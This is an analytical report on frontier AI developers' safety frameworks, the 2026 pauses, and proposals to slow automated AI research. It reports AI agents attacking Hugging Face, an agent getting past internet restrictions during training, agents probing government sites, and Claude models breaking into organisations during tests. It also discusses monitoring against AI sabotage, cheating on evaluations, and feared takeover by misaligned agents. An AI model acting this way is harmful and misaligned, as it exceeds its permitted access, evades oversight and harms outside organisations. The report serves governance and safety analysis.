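Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, requires the company to have strong security controls, mainly against theft of model weights, at the High level for AI self-improvement. At the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The halt has no minimum length, and the company itself decides when the standard is good enough. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these requirements may soon change.

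The duty at the High level did not prevent OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which had reached High for self-improvement. OpenAI has not yet rated any model Critical for AI research, but it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking on 1 September. It began giving the model to customers two days later, limiting the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group.

Google DeepMind mostly recommends security measures. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, it recommends roughly RAND level 3 once AI progress has substantially accelerated, and level 4 once a model could automate the work of a research team. It recommends these levels for the whole industry, because one company's security achieves much less if thieves can take an equivalent model from another. In the same version, the company said it would review the safety argument before large-scale internal use of models that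 reach either threshold. Such a review could keep a model from being used in research, but in its 2026 framework the company guarantees a full assessment only before an external release.

### The competitor clauses

Anthropic has replaced its pause pledge with a promise to delay development in two situations. First, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Second, if all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too.

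Neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That may well be the usual situation, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic can still pause in such a race, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. If it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify going ahead, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors.

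OpenAI's safeguards apply by default, but the company may lower them if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. A careless competitor can therefore allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards, whereas at Anthropic it can keep the duty to delay from arising.

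RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, makes a numerical case for such clauses. Suppose a company believes AI has an 80% chance of going well if that company builds it first, and 60% if anyone else does. By its own estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is valid, but any developer that thinks itself the most careful can use it, and several could at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

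Critics reply that the new policy restrains nobody. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He gives more weight to the risk reports, the published safety goals and the points where the company's leaders can veto a big advance.

### Which duties add time

| Duty | Developer | Kind | Does it add time to respond? |
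|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at Critical | OpenAI | Delays the next generation | Yes, but it applies late |
| Delay when clearly ahead, or when all rivals are careful | Anthropic | Delays the next generation | Yes, if either condition holds |
| Safety review before large-scale internal use | Google DeepMind | Could delay a model's use in research | Yes, if a failed review stops the use |
| Security against theft | All three | Reduces harm | Indirectly |
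| Logging and monitoring of internal work | Anthropic | Reduces harm | Only if an alert stops the work |
| Alignment tests and searches for weak safeguards | Anthropic | Reduces harm | Rarely |
| Risk reports and outside review | Anthropic | Informs others | Only if someone acts on them |
| Announcement of lowered safeguards | OpenAI | Informs others | Only if someone acts on it |

Security adds time by keeping other groups from stealing the weights of a model that speeds up research. A thief could begin accelerating from the same point, and governments would have one more developer to deal with. Tight security can also slow the company's own researchers. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter.

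Monitoring matters most if AI systems try to sabotage the research. It also shortens the time between a problem and its discovery, which helps when research moves fast. But the plan doesn't require safety work to grow along with the research. Anthropic conservatively estimates that about 6% of the computation it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. That share could fall to 3% without breaching any of the duties above.

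### How much progress happens during a response

Suppose a company declares its threshold met at twice the old pace, and the pace then doubles every six months. The starting point is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the doubling is purely illustrative. After *T* months, the company has made this many months of old-rate progress:

$$P(T) = \frac{12}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/6}-1\right)$$

The next 12 months then contain about 4.3 years of progress at the old rate, and the pace reaches 10x after about 14 months. If the pace stays at 2x, the same 12 months contain two years of progress at the old rate.

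| Response | Time it takes | Old-rate progress at a steady 2x | Old-rate progress if the pace doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week preparation | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Shortest gap between Anthropic's risk reports | 3 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| Longest gap between them | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| A year-long security project | 12 months | 2 years | 4.3 years |
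| A law that takes two years | 24 months | 4 years | 21.6 years |

Which assumption is right hardly matters for responses of up to three months, but for a year-long project it matters more than the uncertainty in METR's starting figure. At a steady pace, METR's confidence interval implies between 1.5 and 2.8 years of progress at the old rate in one year. In the last row, the assumption of an accelerating pace implies a pace of 32x after two years, but research would probably hit some limit before then.

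If a company needs a precaution ready before its models advance as far as they would have in two years at the old rate, it has 12 months at a steady 2x and seven and a half months on the rising path. A late declaration uses up some of that time. If Anthropic's pace reached 2x in mid-July and then followed the rising path, it would reach 10x 14 months later, in mid-September 2027. The November declaration would have left ten of those months.

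If OpenAI's halt depends on the observed pace, it comes very late on the rising path. The pace passes 5x after eight months. If "several months" means three, the halt begins after 11 months, at 7x and after progress that would have taken 3.7 years at the old rate. If it means six, the halt begins after 14 months, at 10x and after 5.8 years' worth of progress. If the pace stayed at 2x, it would never trigger a halt.

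A complete stop of six weeks delays everything on the rising path by six weeks, so 10x arrives after a little over 15 months instead of 14. The gain is modest unless the company uses the six weeks well. A partial stop gains less. If a company delays only its next big training run, its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the run will start with those improvements.

### The pauses of 2026

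Companies paused work in 2026, mostly because something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two pauses that followed. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks, a pause it announced on 18 August, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. A threshold also played a part in August, but it was the one for hacking. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical, and had paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet tighter controls.

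OpenAI paused again in September. By 25 September it had said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that got past internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI made resuming conditional on confidence in additional safeguards and set no date. RogerDearnaley estimates that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn.

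Claude models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic then halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. Both companies still released new flagship models in the first three days of September.

Incidents are poor triggers for slowing research because they happen only after safeguards have failed, and a company can double its pace without having one. But they had an effect that thresholds for AI research had not yet had, possibly because an attack on another company is public and leaves little room to argue about definitions.

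The exception is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had decided to require better security and alignment before training the next generation, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is close to how an if-then commitment should work, though no clause in Anthropic's policy required it. The declaration of 10 November didn't cause it either, because Tech Trenches found the delay in the prospectus of 26 October, in the section on risks to investors.

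Anthropic used the delay for safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI now finds across the industry, but it also suggests that much security work remained when the company reached its threshold. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

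Outsiders can't check the length of the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suspects the company had just finished pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. METR's dates are consistent with this, since Anthropic finished training Model 4 in September or October, but they don't confirm it. Tech Trenches is scornful of the announcement but believes Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

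### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large frontier developer must describe in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. At a steady 2x, three months would bring as much progress as six months at the old rate, so a summary could be that far out of date before the next one arrives. The law has no threshold for automated research and doesn't require anyone to slow down.

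New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. Illinois has turned to audits, which can establish whether a company did what it promised. An audit therefore adds response time only if keeping the promise would.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest risk tier they have reached. For loss of control, this is close to the dated forecast that Anthropic's November filing lacked. But a recital in the AI Act, the law behind the code, exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service. A model that speeds up research without reaching customers may therefore be exempt.

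The laws mostly hold companies to documents they write themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its AI research threshold, while separate compliance frameworks cover laws such as Senate Bill 53. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic could abandon the precautions attached to its AI research threshold without breaching the framework that California enforces. Calvin also criticises a draft federal bill, which Anthropic shared with Congress, because it would override significant parts of state law.

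## Proposals to space out model generations

California's Senate Bill 53 allows a company to start using a new model to develop its successor on the day training ends. During 2026, outside researchers and leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed ways to delay that use. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei linked to it when he began arguing for pacing in September.

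### A waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He believes an extra year or two for alignment research would greatly reduce the risk.

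He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. On 30 November he added five principles for legislation, described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when staff begin using it, and before release. A government agency, or a third party it authorised, would test and audit the models and could block training, internal use or release.

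One principle would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and would let the agency extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that starts when training ends. During that time, staff can't use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make later models more capable, but they can use it for safety and security work if the company has found it safe to use internally. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

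Fourteen days is enough time for a review like the 24-hour one of Mythos Preview, but not for the four weeks of outside testing that the European code recommends. A 90-day wait would cover the imaginary developer's ten-week test and leave almost three weeks to act on the results. A 60-day wait would end ten days before the test was finished.

The wait also limits how often AI can improve itself. Even if a company could build models instantly, a new model could help build the next one only four times a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 times with a 14-day wait.

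However, a company could keep training new models with help from its older ones, so generations might arrive as often as before. Someone also has to decide which models the proposals cover. The legal version would apply only to models that are much more capable, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger the waiting period.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) mentions a proposal by Lifland and others that combines a mandatory lag with a cap on the computation a company may use for capabilities research. A cap is easier to check than most rules because inspectors can count chips and hours. They would find it harder to separate capabilities research from safety research, since a better training method can serve both.

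A cap on computation slows research less if labour can easily replace computation. If computation makes up two-thirds of research costs and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, halving computation cuts research output by 37%. If AI labour is plentiful and the elasticity is 0.5, the same cut reduces output by almost half.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't see when a training run ends or what staff do with the model afterwards, so a waiting period needs inspectors. Amodei bases his proposal on banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

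On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. METR can publish without approval, though Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, for example, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

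These terms are much narrower than those for METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, under which the company could remove anything that wasn't already public. If the new terms had applied to that study, what Anthropic could remove would have depended largely on how broadly it interpreted "architecture".

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he calls the arrangement a pilot and predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes the commitment but says that companies have not delivered fully employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to protect. If Anthropic broke its 14-day rule, evaluators could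 report it, but someone else would have to act.

### Stopping at a set level

Other proposals would halt development when models reach a certain level, however long that takes. The critic who called OpenAI's Critical threshold too late proposes that the company halt development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. He chose two months because a good researcher takes about that long to produce a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He wants an independent body to make the judgement, noting that GPT-5.5's system card listed outside evaluators for biology and hacking but none for AI self-improvement.

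Two months is about 340 working hours. It would be hard to tell when a model reached that limit. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depend on how METR counts cheating. If time horizons double every 89 days, models would reach the limit in about 14 months by the lowest estimate and within a month by the highest.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it, and one said that a more concrete line would be less relevant to the danger of an intelligence explosion.

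On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits on a different measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he recommends using perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token in data it was not trained on. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the two models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% and 40%, respectively. New abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8, which is about 45% on the same assumption.

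Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they can monitor AI better, for example with a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects AI to help with that work, but probably not fast enough to keep up with a full acceleration in pretraining.

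With perplexity, unlike effective compute, nobody has to work out how much of a gain came from chips and how much from methods. But perplexity covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have missed the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024.

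Companies also train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki acknowledges this but believes open companies could find a way to compare models. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters observed that he doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

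Bodkin and colleagues report that Amodei's September essay included capability checkpoints. His November principles contain a related rule that a model reaching a given capability level would need matching safety and security, and that the authorities could block its training or deployment until it had them. This resembles the if-then commitments in company frameworks, but a government would decide whether a model had met the condition.

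A regulator would also need to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs AI security research at the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, examines how to do this and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a rule against any use of AI to build AI would stop nearly all the company's work. OpenAI proposed in June that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation measure recursive self-improvement for the US government, according to the institute's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

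### Auditing what staff understand

Bodkin and colleagues would make a company stop when its staff no longer understand the research that AI does for them. Outside auditors with long-term access would choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence, the staff would explain without using AI what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Each important aspect would need at least one person there who understood it, but nobody would have to explain how a neural network works internally beyond what the field already knows.

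The auditors would then pass the work, pass it with conditions or fail it. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release, even for internal use, of any system that depends on the work until auditors confirmed that the staff had closed the gap. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Staff could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal.

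The auditors would need to check only a sample of a company's work. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest number for one quarter of the year. If only 5% of the work would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance of catching a failure.

They also looked for signs that people are paying less attention, using data from 2,135 open-source AI repositories. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the earlier rate for contributions with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Because the rate fell in both groups, the decline is hard to attribute to AI-written code alone. Companies may review their private code differently.

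No company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot, but it would not commit the company to stopping work.

### Whether the proposals would work at 5x

At five times the old pace, the imaginary developer finishes a generation about every five weeks, but its tests still take ten weeks. Some of the proposals would work better than others at that pace.

| Proposal | Measure | What would have to wait or stop | Who would check | At 5x |
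|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Days since training ended | Use of the model in capabilities research | Anthropic, with METR inside | Too short for most tests |
| 60- to 90-day wait | The same | The same | Government agency | Limits feedback, but untested models accumulate |
| Cap on research computation | Chips and hours | Research above the cap | Inspectors | Only with a very low cap |
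| Two-month time horizon | Length of tasks AI can do | Further development | Independent body | Only if long tasks are ready beforehand |
| Perplexity limit | Skill at predicting text | Crossing the limit | Undecided | Works for pretraining, misses reasoning |
| Comprehension audits | Staff's understanding | Releases that depend on the work | Embedded auditors | Slows the company to a pace that staff can follow |

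With a 90-day wait, the models doing research would be two or three generations behind the newest, and each would have finished its ten-week test. That would be better than using each new model immediately. But if the older models could sustain the 5x speedup, the company would still produce a new model every five weeks, and testers would have about two tests running at any time.

Going by the elasticities above, a cap would have to cut the computation used for research by 80% to 91% to bring a 5x pace back to the old one. A cap set before the acceleration would probably be too loose, and governments revise rules slowly.

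A time-horizon limit would need preparation. If horizons also grew five times as fast, they would double about every 18 days and go from 16 hours to two months in about 11 weeks. Timing an expert on a two-month task takes two months, so testers who started when the acceleration began would have only a week or two to spare.

Comprehension audits adapt best to faster AI research, because people don't read faster when AI does more of the work. A company whose research outpaced its staff's understanding would start failing audits and have to slow down. Shorter generations would each get fewer audits, though. Seventeen audits a quarter is six or seven per five-week generation, which gives roughly an 85% chance of catching a failure if a quarter of the work is bad, but only about 30% if 5% is. A company could also pass every audit before anyone had finished testing the model, so the audits would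 complement a waiting period rather than replace it.

### Objections to slowing down

American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on the November essay, says Amodei puts American models no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases. Suppose an American company leads by nine months of progress at the old pace and returns to that pace, while a Chinese rival moves twice as fast. The rival would catch up in nine months and could then be the first to build much more powerful AI, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

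Amodei accepts that a slowdown mustn't let China overtake the United States. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants stricter controls on advanced chips, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Automated researchers run on chips, so chip controls may matter more as AI does more of the research. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei implies. Neither argument helps if China develops good enough chips itself, and nobody has found a way to verify a Chinese promise to slow down.

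Within the United States, a company that slows down alone may only fall behind. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and its employee Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker. Altman's promise covered evaluators but did not include a waiting period. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but he expects that research won't slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse, but the models would still speed up research inside the companies.

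Amodei replies that the rules should apply to every frontier developer. He acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, and that laws take time, so he wants voluntary standards to develop alongside legislation. A 14-day wait is a small enough burden that other companies could copy it, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that they would accept 90 days.

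Compliance is hard to verify even with inspectors inside a company. Staff could describe work as safety research when it also makes models more capable, and six evaluators can't examine every experiment. A rule based on a date or an amount of computation leaves less room for this than one based on the purpose of the work. In comprehension audits, auditors who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to fail it. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues propose is mandatory audits by auditors the company doesn't choose.

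Slowing down could also delay cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of a delay of even a few months. He responds that progress will still seem fast even with a slowdown. Doctors and scientists could also keep using models that are already public during a waiting period. A halt to releases would directly delay the medical benefits of new models, and Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

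Critics also distrust the people who would run the system. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules for the largest companies to let them shut out newcomers. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted in June that Anthropic was calling for brakes in a race it was helping to lead. Amodei answers the concern about officials by saying that agencies should be required to follow clear procedures before blocking a model. His suggested waiting period would apply to the companies with the most capable models, including his own, so it would give smaller rivals time to catch up.

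Mowshowitz worries that the rules would be too weak. He agrees with requiring risk reports and audits, but doubts that they would constrain a company determined to comply only formally.

Companies also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. OpenAI's June proposal would write parts of existing state laws into federal law and then override the states, while Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, a law is more likely in the new Congress, where Democrats have a majority, but President Trump could veto it.
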